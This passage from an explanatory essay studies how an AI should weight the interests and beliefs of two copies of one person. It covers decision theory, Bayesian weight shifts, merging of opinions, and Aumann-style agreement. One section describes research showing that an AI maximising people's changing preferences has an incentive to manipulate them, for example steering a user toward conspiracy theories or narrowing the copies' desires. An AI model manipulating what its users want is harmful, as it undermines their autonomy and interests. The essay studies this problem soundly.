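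A deeper difficulty is where the probability comes from. Suppose one copy will wake in Ana's old body and the other in a new one, and Ana feels 90% sure that she will be the one in the old body. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving all the comfort money to the old body scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and an even split scores 7, so the copy in the new body gets nothing, even though she will remember being Ana just as vividly as the other copy does. Nothing either copy sees could show that 90% was too high, because everyone already expected one copy to wake in each body. A probability that no evidence can correct looks more like a measure of how much Ana cares about each copy. If so, the proposal amounts to weighting the copies by how much she already cares about them, and it gives her no further guidance on what the weights should be. The better argument for equal weights is probably that, at the split,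 nothing about either copy gives Ana a reason to favour her.

A related argument is that a selfish agent who is about to be copied would want to become an average utilitarian across its copies, ranking plans by the copies' mean welfare. This differs from the average utilitarianism of population ethics. Suppose four copies each have a welfare of 10, and killing one would raise the other three to 12. The average among the living would rise from 10 to 12. But an agent who might turn out to be any of the four has a one-in-four chance of being killed. Counting death as 0, it expects 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 0 = 9, so it rejects the plan. The average that matters to the agent therefore includes every copy that wakes up after the split, even those that later die. As long as the number of copies is fixed, ranking plans by this average is the same as ranking them by total welfare.

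### Would the copies keep the deal?

Ana may like these terms more before the split than her copies do afterwards. In the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, an egoist about to be copied wants whichever copy gets the choice to give two units of pleasure to the other, but afterwards that copy takes one unit for itself. If Ana has an even chance of being the one who chooses, she expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units from a plan to take and 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit from a plan to give. If both copies faced this choice, they would each take one unit, though they could have had two each by giving.

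An AI that weights the copies equally scores taking at 0.5 and giving at 1, as Ana did, and the split does not change its answer. The deal is therefore safe when the AI decides. If a copy decides, the outcome depends on what kind of egoist she is, and Dai describes three kinds.

One kind of agent values only what it will itself perceive. After the split, it does not perceive the other copy's pleasure, so it takes the unit and breaks the deal. If it foresees this, it will want to become a different kind of agent before it is copied.

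An egoist whose aims contain a fixed description of whom to serve keeps the deal, because neither copy changes whom it serves after the split. If both copies fit the description equally well, the chooser cares about both and gives away the two units. If only the copy in the old body fits, both copies will serve that one, which would be bad for the other copy.

The remaining kind, which stops caring about anyone who has seen something different, takes the unit too. An AI built this way would want to freeze its values while it still cared about both copies, which would turn it into the fixed-description kind. A human might instead decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and rewind them to an earlier state. Dai points out that if she rewinds them to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. Either change would preserve the deal, but a copy who has already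 stopped caring about the other has little motive to make one.

Egoists of the first and third kinds may later reject what they wanted earlier, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a standard test for this. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10, and both of these egoists refuse. An "updateless" agent pays, because it does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. A footnote in the paper compares this to a utilitarian maximising welfare across possible selves. Ana's policy does the same for two selves who will both exist.

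Demski and colleagues also prove that an agent which chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its success depends only on how it behaves. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the two score equally. If Ana's AI fits this description, it has no reason of its own to abandon her terms. They do not find the result very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision-maker.

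Ana's copies are later decision-makers, and on one view they have no obligation to her. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* treats a person at different times as different agents who may need to coordinate, drawing on the philosopher Brian Hedden. On this view, if the earlier self can actually bind the later one, it should do so whenever that is beneficial. But merely intending that the later self will do something doesn't oblige her to do it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. The copy making the choice knows which copy she is and has no duty to reason as if she didn't.

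People do often carry out their earlier plans. According to DiGiovanni, this is because the later self usually has her own reasons to do so, such as the guilt she would feel if she gave away a friend's secret. Ana's copies might feel similar guilt toward each other, particularly in the first few weeks. But Ana would be unwise to rely on that guilt for the rest of both copies' lives when she can leave the decisions to the AI.

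### If a copy comes to want something else

Suppose Ana-2 loses interest in malaria and becomes interested in seabirds. This doesn't change the copies' weights, which depend only on their predictions. But the theorem takes each principal's utility function as given, so Ana has to specify in the policy whether the AI serves her copies' aims as they were at the split or as they later become.

If the AI serves the copies' original aims, all the malaria money still goes to malaria. If it serves their later aims, it maximises 0.5 × (M + C₁) + 0.5 × (S + C₂), where S is Ana-2's score for the seabirds. Malaria then counts for half as much as before. The Ana who writes the policy cares about malaria and is indifferent to seabirds, so she would see this as a loss. But she might also want her future selves to be free to change their minds. Since a utility function can depend on the whole history, Ana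 can give a higher score to futures in which the AI respects her copies' later wishes. Serving their later aims is then one of her fixed aims, and the theorem still applies.

Neither choice is safe when the AI can influence what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who does not want his AI to expose him to conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so an AI that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him. The AI that serves Ana's copies would have a similar incentive to steer Ana-2 towards pleasures that are easy to provide. It could also gain by making the copies want the same things, since they are easier to satisfy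 when they agree than when they compete.

An AI that serves a person's original aims can keep those aims from changing. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he would later have come to question them. If Ana is copied during a bad year, the AI may hold both copies to what she wanted then.

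Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. His AI could push him into becoming one. Copying him wouldn't make the AI's decision any easier, because if it pushed only one of the two copies, that copy would hate being a poet and the other would still long to be one. The paper compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Every rule either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations the AI can do nothing.

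The AI could also treat a change in a person's aims as a discovery about what they wanted all along. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this as a partial solution, in which the AI serves underlying preferences that the person does not fully know at first. On this view, two copies start with the same underlying preferences, so what one copy discovers about its preferences is also evidence about the other's.

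Suppose the AI begins with a 20% probability that, deep down, Ana cares more about seabirds than malaria. If she does, a copy who thinks hard about it has a 60% chance of switching to seabirds. If she doesn't, the chance is 10%. When Ana-2 switches, the AI compares 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 with 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and its probability for seabirds rises to 60%. This gives it grounds to redirect the whole fund, including the half that Ana-1 thinks of as hers. But if Ana-1 has thought just as hard and still prefers malaria, the AI multiplies those two results by 0.4 and 0.9, the chances of a copy not switching in each case. This gives 0.048 and 0.072, and the probability drops to 40%. Copies therefore provide a check that a single person lacks. If they keep reaching the same new view by different routes, they have probably discovered something, and if they reach different views, their aims are more likely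 to be drifting.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that this approach avoids the harder case, in which a well-informed person's values really change. Ana-2 may simply have become somebody who loves seabirds, without discovering anything about Ana.

A comment under *Where do selfish values come from?* suggests that an agent might start out unsure whom its selfish aims are about and learn this through observation, so its aims never really change. The commenter thinks this leads back to the egoist with a fixed description. It seems unlikely to save Ana's deal, because a copy who has "learned" that her aims were always about Ana-1 has no more reason to give two units to Ana-2.

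Ana could instead write a policy that sorts changes by their cause, so that a year of reading about seabirds counts and a head injury does not. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preference, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may ignore. A change is legitimate if the person reached it by weighing all the information, and may be illegitimate if they chose without that deliberation. The AI has to know why a preference changed before it can apply this distinction.

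She could also treat her two kinds of aim differently. She presumably wanted each copy to be comfortable by that copy's own standards, so the AI can follow their current tastes when providing for their comfort. The malaria money was for a purpose that both copies shared at the split, so she has more reason to hold the AI to it unless both of them move away from it after reflection. The AI would still have an incentive to influence them, but one copy could not redirect the largest sum just by having a change of heart.

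### Who can change the policy later?

So far the copies have had no way to change the policy Ana wrote. The theorem does not cover principals who keep some control over the AI, but Critch and Russell note that a contract of this kind works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after it has settled their bets. Ana's policy settles no bets between her copies, so neither copy will lose influence because of a wrong forecast and want to back out for that reason, as the losing principal on the frozen lake might.

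The copies may want to back out for other reasons. Suppose Ana knows that one copy will fall ill but not which. With equal weights, the AI gives the whole comfort sum to the ill copy, who values it at 16, so before the split Ana expects 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0 = 8. The arrangement works as insurance. If either copy can leave with half the money whenever she likes, the healthy copy will leave, because half the money is worth 7 to her and staying gets her nothing. The other half is worth 8 to the ill copy, so Ana's expectation falls to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5. If either copy can reset the AI by herself, Ana has only stated an intention that doesn't bind the copies, and DiGiovanni's objection applies in full.

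Requiring both copies to consent protects the insurance, since the ill copy will refuse, but it also allows changes that Ana would have had good reason to forbid. Suppose each copy finds a different clue about the next cake. Ana-1's clue makes her 90% sure it is red, and Ana-2's makes her 90% sure it is green. Each now values the old bet at 27 and an even split at 20, so both ask the AI to switch to the bet. The clues are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so anyone who had seen both would be back at 50% and would value the bet at only 15 for each copy. If Ana had thought of this case in advance, she would have told the AI to refuse even if both copies asked.

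Ana would want to allow some changes to the policy, because she may have made a mistake that both copies can see, or failed to imagine something that later matters a great deal to them. A reasonable rule might be that the AI accepts an amendment only if both copies still want it after hearing each other's evidence. In the cake example, honest copies who shared their clues would lose interest in the bet. But the rule also lets either copy block an amendment to get better terms. If the policy has an obvious flaw that hurts Ana-1 more, Ana-2 can refuse to fix it unless Ana-1 gives up some weight. Ana can reduce this risk by stating in the policy that no amendment may change the weights, although Ana-2 could still ask for something else in return.

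## How far do the weights move if the copies have already seen different things?

If somebody copies Ana while she sleeps, Ana-1 and Ana-2 can adopt a policy only afterwards, when each has already seen things the other has not. If each copy judges the policy by her own posterior and they exchange no evidence, the weights can move, as they did for Alice and Bob. But if both copies also update correctly on what the AI later sees, the weights usually settle before either copy's weight reaches zero.

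Critch lists this kind of situation among the limits of the theorem, which assumes that the principals have already learned what they can from each other's beliefs. If they haven't, Alice might even give up some weight in exchange for what Bob knows. Copies who know they have seen different things might refuse the policy, but first we need to know how it would affect them.

### When a shift in weight costs a copy something

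If the copies have the same beliefs and the same aims, the AI has one set of probabilities and one utility function, so it acts as it would for a single person. If their beliefs match but their aims differ, the weights stay constant, as in Harsanyi's case.

Ana-1 and Ana-2 might have the same aims but different beliefs, with Ana-1 75% confident that the vaccine works and Ana-2 25% confident. The AI starts with equal weights and then sees another trial go well. A good result has a 75% chance if the vaccine works and a 25% chance if it doesn't, so Ana-1 gave it a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, and Ana-2 gave it 37.5%. These become their new weights. The trial also raises Ana-1's confidence to 90% and Ana-2's to 50%. The weighted average is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 75%, the same as for a single person who started at 50% and saw one good trial.

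This always happens when the aims are identical. The formula then takes the weighted average of the copies' starting probabilities and updates it by Bayes' rule, which statisticians call Bayesian model averaging. Ana-2's opinion now counts for less, but she has lost nothing to Ana-1, because the AI still spends the whole fund on what they both want. The copies cannot bet against each other because neither has anything the other wants to win. The imaginary coin in the proof is also less strange here, because with only one set of aims it concerns only facts.

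A copy can lose influence over what she wants only when both beliefs and aims differ. Ana's copies share the malaria aim M but each has her own comfort, C₁ or C₂. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that the copies gave to everything the AI has observed. The AI then maximises

(w₁P₁E₁[M] + w₂P₂E₂[M]) + w₁P₁E₁[C₁] + w₂P₂E₂[C₂].

The bracketed part is model averaging. Outside the brackets, when w₂P₂ falls relative to w₁P₁, the AI gives up less of Ana-1's comfort for the sake of Ana-2's.

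### Ten cakes each

Suppose a factory makes red and green cakes and sends them to both copies' cities. At the split, Ana thinks the share of red cakes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Before the copies adopt a policy, each opens ten boxes. Ana-1 finds 8 red cakes and Ana-2 finds 2.

Someone who starts with this uniform prior and sees r red and g green cakes should give the next one a probability of (r + 1)/(r + g + 2) of being red. Ana-1's probability is therefore 9/12, or 75%, and Ana-2's is 3/12, or 25%. Their posteriors over the share of red cakes are the Beta distributions Beta(9,3) and Beta(3,9). The two numbers in each are the red and green counts plus one, so each further cake adds one to the matching number.

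The copies now adopt a policy with equal weights, and the AI starts receiving cakes from the same factory. The first two are red and the third is green. For each cake, the table shows the probability of its colour under each copy's beliefs, updated on the earlier cakes.

| Cake | Ana-1's probability | Ana-2's probability | Ratio of weights | Ana-1's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9/12 | 3/12 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
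| Red | 10/13 | 4/13 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| Green | 3/14 | 9/14 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |

The second red cake multiplies the ratio by 2.5, down from 3 for the first, because Ana-2's beliefs have already moved towards red. If 60 of the first 100 cakes are red, the ratio reaches about 8.9 to 1, and the next red cake would multiply it by only 1.1. If the true share is 60%, the ratio tends towards 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, where 1.5 is the true ratio of red cakes to green ones and 6 is the number of extra red cakes that Ana-1 saw in private.

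By comparison, two principals could disagree about the first cake exactly as much as the copies did but, like Alice and Bob with their daily cakes, never revise their beliefs. One always gives red a 75% chance and the other 25%. Each red cake triples the ratio of their weights and each green one divides it by three, so after 60 red cakes and 40 green ones the ratio is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

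The ratio between the copies' weights may be modest by comparison, but it can still greatly change what the AI does. If the copies value cake as Alice and Bob did, Ana-1 gets a whole cake whenever her weight is above two-thirds, so she gets all three in the table, including the green one. The AI also uses these weights to allocate the money for comfort. Suppose that Ana-2 falls ill after the hundredth cake, that both copies had given this the same probability, and that the whole sum would be worth 16 to her and 10 to Ana-1. With equal weights, the AI would give it all to Ana-2. But if Ana-2's weight is only 10% because she opened an unusual set of boxes, giving her the money scores 1.6 and giving it to Ana-1 scores 9, so the AI gives it all to Ana-1.

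The cakes can affect the malaria fund too. Suppose the copies still put the probability that the vaccine is better at 75% and 25%, and neither thinks cakes have anything to do with vaccines. After 100 cakes, the AI puts about 90% of the weight on all of Ana-1's beliefs, so its own probability that the vaccine is better rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. Someone who had read about both trials would still be at 50%, so both copies may be worse off, although neither gains at the other's expense.

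The AI also overreacts to the cakes themselves. Someone who had seen all twenty private cakes, ten of them red, would give the next cake a 50% chance of being red, and one more red cake would raise that to 52%. The average of the two copies' opinions also starts at 50%, but one red cake raises it to 65%.

### Why the shift levels off

Let P be the shared prior, e what a copy saw in private before adopting the policy, and o what the AI has observed since. By Bayes' rule, the copy gives the AI's observations the probability

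P(o | e) = P(o) × P(e | o) / P(e).

A copy who had seen nothing since the split would give them P(o). Relative to her, having seen e multiplies a copy's weight by

P(e | o) / P(e),

which is the probability of the private evidence in light of what the AI has seen, divided by its probability at the split. For the ratio between two copies who have both seen something, we divide one such factor by the other.

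Under Ana's uniform prior, every number of red cakes from 0 to 10 was equally likely, so finding 8 and finding 2 each had a probability of 1/11. The AI's first red cake raises the probability of finding 8 to 1.5/11 and lowers the probability of finding 2 to 0.5/11. The factors are 1.5 and 0.5, which gives the ratio of 3 in the table.

Since P(e | o) cannot exceed 1, private evidence can raise a copy's weight, relative to that of a copy who saw nothing, by at most a factor of 1/P(e). This resembles the limit on the robot's blended forecast. The shared prior is a mixture in which worlds where e happens make up a fraction P(e), so it gives any observations at least P(e) times the probability that Ana-1 gives them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this property of mixtures, called dominance, to show that a learner's predictions come to match those of the true model if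 the mixture includes that model.

Ana-1's factor has a limit of 11, but further cakes never raise it that high. If the AI learns that the true share is 60%, the probability of finding 8 red in 10 is 12.1%, so her factor is 0.121 × 11 = 1.33. For Ana-2, the probability of finding 2 is 1.06%, so her factor is 0.117. The ratio of 11.4 between their factors therefore comes mostly from Ana-2's loss of weight. If a third copy had opened no boxes and all three had started with equal weights, Ana-1 would end up with 54%, the third copy with 41% and Ana-2 with 5%.

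There is no similar limit on how much a copy can lose. If nearly every cake turned out to be red, Ana-2's factor would be close to zero. It could not reach zero, because she found 8 green cakes, and no true observation can show that something that happened was impossible.

Ana-1 would reach the full factor of 11 if the AI later found a note recording that 8 of her 10 cakes were red. She was already certain of that, while someone who had seen nothing would have given it a probability of 1/11. Ana-2, after seeing her own boxes, would have given it only 0.57%, so the ratio of Ana-1's weight to Ana-2's would rise to 174 to 1. If the AI then found a similar note about Ana-2's cakes, the weights would return to 50:50, because each copy would have gained equally from a note recording what she already knew.

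The limit can be very high for copies who have lived apart for a long time. Any detailed record of a year had a tiny probability at the split, so 1/P(e) is very large. But most of those details are unrelated to what the AI sees. Ana-1's breakfast, for example, is equally probable whatever colour the cakes are, so it cancels out of P(e | o)/P(e). It would matter only if the AI found out what she had eaten.

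Each copy thinks she is unlikely to end up far behind. By Ana-2's own probabilities, the expected ratio of Ana-1's weight to hers is always 1, because averaging P₁(o)/P₂(o) with the probabilities P₂(o) adds up P₁(o) over every possible observation, which comes to 1. So she gives at most a 10% chance to the ratio ever reaching 10 to 1 against her. In the cake example, the ratio would settle at 11.4 or above only if the share of red were 60% or more, and she gives that a 0.6% chance. Ana-1 is equally confident that she won't end up that far behind. But someone who had seen all twenty cakes would think there was about a 35% chance that one copy or the other would.

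### Merging of opinions

The ratio stops moving because the copies' predictions converge. After the hundred cakes, Ana-1 gives a 62% probability that the next cake will be red, and Ana-2 gives 56%. Once they give nearly the same probabilities to everything the AI might see next, its observations can barely change the ratio.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains a general theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 about two people who start with different beliefs and then watch the same stream of events. If neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, both can be certain that their forecasts will merge. That is, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event, including events that depend on the whole endless future, will shrink to zero. The proof uses the fact that the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the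 events so far settles at a finite number above zero. The AI multiplies the starting ratio of weights by this same ratio, so the weights settle too.

*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the condition is natural for Bayesians but can be restrictive for forecasters in general. However, *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that it is essentially necessary for merging.

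Copies almost meet this condition automatically. If they follow Bayes' rule, both still rule out whatever Ana had ruled out at the split, though they may have ruled out more since. After seeing a single green cake, Ana-1 can rule out that the factory makes only red ones, while a copy who has seen only red cakes can't. This doesn't prevent merging, because what Ana-1 ruled out is false. Someone with both copies' evidence would rule out everything that either copy did, so she could apply the theorem to herself and each copy in turn, and be certain that both copies' forecasts would merge with hers. The gap would persist if one copy had ruled out the truth. In one of QuantEcon's examples, a forecaster is sure that a coin lands heads less than half the time. If it actually lands heads more than half the time, this forecaster and an open-minded one end up as far apart as possible.

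The theorem does not quite cover a factory whose true share is exactly 60%. Ana spread her prior over every share, so she gave each exact value a probability of zero, and a result that holds with probability one under her prior may fail for any particular value. Beker and Espino (2007) cover this case in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*. They study traders who know that each event is an independent draw with fixed but unknown chances, and whose priors are spread smoothly around the truth. The ratio of the probabilities that two such traders gave to the past still settles with probability one, and its limit is the height of one trader's prior curve at the true value divided by the height of the other's. The copies' curves are Beta(9,3) and Beta(3,9), whose heights at 60% are the same 1.33 and 0.117 as before.

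The traders eventually agree about the chances, but their wealth doesn't return to what it would have been if they had agreed all along. Similarly, Ana's copies end up with the same opinion of the factory, but their weights stay at 11.4 to 1, because their later agreement is no reason to reverse bets the policy has already settled.

The weights can keep moving even if the copies come to agree about the next cake. In another of Beker and Espino's examples, two traders give slightly different chances to each event. Both approach the true 50%, but so slowly that their small differences keep moving the weights. The ratio of their weights swings forever, getting arbitrarily close to zero and arbitrarily large. The copies are protected from this because they share a common prior and have updated it on only a little private evidence, which isn't true of these traders.

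Even when forecasts do merge, it can take a long time. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic and an optimist watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic starts out giving heads a probability of 11% and the optimist 89%, and their beliefs mirror each other as the copies' do. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, but their largest disagreement about the whole future, on a scale from 0 to 1, has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. The optimist has given the observed flips about 59 times the probability the sceptic gave them, and this ratio is heading towards about 76.

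### What the gap between the copies measures

Both copies started with the same prior and used Bayes' rule correctly, so the gap between their weights reflects only what each happened to find. If they had opened each other's boxes, Ana-2 would have had Ana-1's posterior and, after the same hundred cakes, 90% of the weight. The copy whose private evidence was more typical of what the AI later saw gets more weight, even if the other copy drew the right conclusion from everything she had.

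Living apart for longer doesn't by itself widen the gap between the copies' weights. Suppose the true share of red cakes is 60% and each copy opens 100 boxes. Ana-1 finds exactly 60 red cakes and Ana-2 finds 50, a shortfall that large happening roughly one time in forty. The ratio of Ana-1's weight to Ana-2's eventually settles at about 7.9 to 1. If they had each opened 10,000 boxes, an equally unusual shortfall would have led to a ratio of about 7.4 to 1. With more boxes, Ana-2 would be more confident in her estimate, but it would probably be closer to the truth, and these two effects roughly cancel.

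The amount of evidence matters when one copy has more than the other. If Ana-1 finds 600 red cakes in 1,000 and Ana-2 finds 6 in 10, both samples match the true share of 60%, but the ratio of their weights settles at about 9.3 to 1 in Ana-1's favor. Ana-1 is justifiably surer that the share is close to 60%, so she gives higher probabilities to what the AI sees while Ana-2 is still learning the share. She gains this weight whether she made an effort to open more boxes or just lives nearer the shop.

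Among strangers, how people learn can permanently affect their weights even if they all eventually find the truth. Blume and Easley describe Bayesian traders who consider different ranges of models, all of which include the true one. Traders with more numbers to estimate learn more slowly, and in the long run they lose their whole share of the wealth to those with fewer. If Alice correctly assumes that the proportion of red is the same all week, while Bob allows for a different proportion each day, Bob's weight will shrink towards zero, although he too will learn that the proportion is 60% every day.

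Private evidence alone can't do this to a copy. After an odd week, Ana-2 might become 99% confident that the share depends on the day. But if Ana gave the simpler theory some probability at the split, Ana-2 still gives it 1%. However many cakes arrive, she gives them at least a hundredth of the probability she would have given them if she were certain of the simpler theory. As the cakes show no weekly pattern, she returns to that theory, and her weight stops falling.

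## Would copies who know they share a prior agree to such a policy?

In the example with ten cakes each, Ana-1's weight rose far above Ana-2's because each copy judged the policy by her own boxes and ignored what the other might have found. Ideal copies would take the other's possible findings into account. Critch and Russell assume that the principals still disagree when they have common knowledge of each other's beliefs, which is impossible for two people who share a prior and update it correctly.

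### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two people have seen quite different evidence.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose it were common knowledge that Ana-1 gives a red cake a 75% chance and Ana-2 gives it 25%. We can list the situations Ana-1 cannot rule out, those Ana-2 could not rule out if one of these were true, and so on. Because the beliefs are common knowledge, Ana-1 gives red 75% and Ana-2 gives it 25% in every situation on the list. If we group the situations by what Ana-1 has seen, red has 75% of the probability in each group and therefore 75% overall. Grouping them by what Ana-2 has seen gives 25% overall by the same reasoning. Both figures come from the same prior, so they can't both be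 right.

Two copies can disagree even when each knows the other's probability. Aumann shows this with an example of four equally likely situations, which also works for a cake that is red in situations 1 and 4 and green in 2 and 3. Ana-1 can tell only whether the situation is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. Ana-2 can tell only whether it is situation 4. Suppose it is situation 1. Ana-1 then gives red a 50% chance, Ana-2 gives it one in three, and each can work out the other's number. But Ana-2 can't rule out situation 3, in which Ana-1 would not know whether Ana-2 was at one in three or certain of red. The copies therefore lack common knowledge of their probabilities and can go on disagreeing. If Ana-1 mentions that she knows Ana-2's number, Ana-2 can rule out situation 3 and moves to 50% too.

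This applies to the AI if we treat each sequence of observations it might make as an event. If the copies have common knowledge of their probabilities for all of these events, P₁ and P₂ are equal after every history, so the weights never change. Critch and Russell add in a footnote that they need to assume only a persistent disagreement that the AI cannot mediate. Ideal copies who can talk to each other won't have such a disagreement either.

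### Why neither copy should take the bet

Suppose again that the copies start at 50% and then find opposite clues about the cake, each of a kind that is right 90% of the time. Ana-1's clue points to red, which would win her the whole cake, and Ana-2's points to green, so each values the bet at 27.

Before signing, Ana-1 should think about when Ana-2 would sign. If Ana-2's clue also pointed to red, the bet would be worth only 3 to Ana-2, and she would refuse. She will accept only if her clue pointed to green. In that case the two clues cancel, the probability of red returns to 50%, and the bet is worth 15 to Ana-1, less than the 20 she would get from sharing the cake.

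Ana-1's figure of 27 was an average over two cases. She gives an 82% chance that Ana-2's clue also pointed to red. In that case the cake is almost certainly red and the bet would be worth 29.6 to her, but Ana-2 turns it down. In the remaining 18% the bet goes ahead and is worth 15. Most of the 27 therefore comes from the case in which Ana-2 turns the bet down.

The clues don't have to be equally strong. If Ana-2's clue were right only 80% of the time, someone who knew both clues would give red a 69% chance, and the bet would be worth about 21 to Ana-1 and 9 to Ana-2. Whatever probability the copies share, the bet is worth a total of 30 to them and sharing the cake is worth 40, so at least one copy must prefer to share.

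Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general version of this for markets. The traders start from an arrangement that was Pareto-optimal before anyone had private information. None of them enjoys risk, and they agree on how to interpret evidence. Each then learns something privately. If it is common knowledge that a new trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, everyone must be indifferent between trading and not trading. If they all strictly dislike risk, they don't trade.

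The argument is that if such a trade left even one person better off, the traders could have agreed at the start to make it whenever this situation arose. Nobody would have expected to lose from that agreement and somebody would have expected to gain, so the starting arrangement could not have been Pareto-optimal. Milgrom and Stokey mention that a colleague named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who refused to join any club that would accept him.

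Their own example shows how far the reasoning may have to go. Two traders consider a one-dollar bet. Trader 1 wins if the outcome is A and Trader 2 wins if it is B. One of five signals occurs, and before it does, both traders give these probabilities to each combination:

| Signal | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

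Trader 1 cannot tell signal 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Trader 2 cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Signal 3 occurs, leaving Trader 1 two-thirds sure of A and Trader 2 two-thirds sure of B. If they reason no further, both accept. Thinking one step further doesn't help, because Trader 2 would lean towards B after either signal 3 or signal 4, so Trader 1 learns nothing from Trader 2's acceptance.

But Trader 1 would certainly refuse after signal 5. So if Trader 2 knows only that the signal is 4 or 5, and Trader 1 accepts, the signal must be 4, which favours A, and Trader 2 should refuse. Therefore, when Trader 1 knows only that the signal is 3 or 4, Trader 2 will accept only if it is 3, and then the odds are even. Trader 2 reaches the same conclusion by reasoning from the other end of the table. The bet can take effect only after signal 3, when it is worth nothing to either trader, and a slight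 dislike of risk is enough to stop it.

If copies with opposite clues had each thought through what the other's request meant, they would never both ask the AI to replace Ana's even split with a bet. Ana therefore has less reason to fear that both will ask.

Copies can still insure each other against illness under the theorem, as Ana did in her policy. If somebody copied her in her sleep and each copy holds half of the comfort money, each expects 7.5 from keeping her half and 8 from the insurance. Their starting point is not Pareto-optimal, so they can both gain from a deal without disagreeing about anything. The insurance policy they adopt has constant weights.

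### From stated opinions to agreement

The copies may not have common knowledge of their beliefs when they first meet, but they can get it by talking. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people with a common prior will end up in agreement if they take turns stating their probabilities and each revises hers in light of the other's. The proof assumes that there are finitely many things each might have seen.

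Reaching agreement can take more than one exchange, because you can't tell from a probability alone how much evidence lies behind it. Aumann makes this point with coin tosses, and it also applies to the boxes of cakes. Ana-1 has found 8 red cakes in 10 and gives the next one a 75% chance of being red. Ana-2 announces 25%. If Ana-2 has found 2 red cakes in 10, the pooled evidence gives 50%. If she has opened only two boxes and found two green cakes, it gives 64%. Ana-1 has to weigh these possibilities by how many boxes she thinks Ana-2 is likely to have opened, and Ana-2 can then learn something from Ana-1's new number. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two people can repeat the same conflicting numbers for as many rounds as you like before they suddenly agree. They learn throughout, because each repetition lets them rule out something the other might have seen.

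Copies who already agree can still learn from telling each other how confident they are. Suppose two copies are each 75% confident that the vaccine works because each has read about one successful trial, and there is an even chance that they read about the same trial. Once both have announced 75%, they should move to 81%. If they had asked each other which trial it was, they would have known to stay at 75% if it was the same one and to move to 90% if it wasn't.

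Agreement may also leave evidence unused. A LessWrong review, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, illustrates this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that their rolls match. Each would say one in six whatever they had rolled, so neither learns anything from the other's answer. If they had shared their numbers, they would have known whether the rolls matched. Ana's copies would be in the same position if each knew the strain of malaria in one of two cities, and a vaccine worked only when the two strains matched.

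Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any small change to the probabilities removes such cases. If the dice are slightly uneven and each face has a different probability, anyone who states her exact chance of a match reveals what she rolled. The result is less reassuring if people round their answers. In the review's example, the chances run from 16.4% to 17.0%, so rounding to the nearest whole percent hides nearly all the information about the roll.

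Recent work, including *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, therefore examines when agreement can be trusted. According to *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), people who nearly agree are also close to what their pooled evidence supports if that evidence is substitutable. Roughly, this means that one person's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. Two trials of the same vaccine probably provide substitutable evidence. The two dice are the opposite, since neither roll is useful without the other.

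The computer scientist Scott Aaronson bounded the length of such conversations, in a result that Nayebi (2025) recounts in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. Two people with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²). For agreement within ten percentage points nine times in ten, that expression equals 1,000. The bound doesn't depend on how many states the world could be in, so it is the same for copies who have lived apart for ten years as for copies who have been apart for a week. Nayebi's own bound covers people without a common prior, and it has an extra term that grows with the number of possible states.

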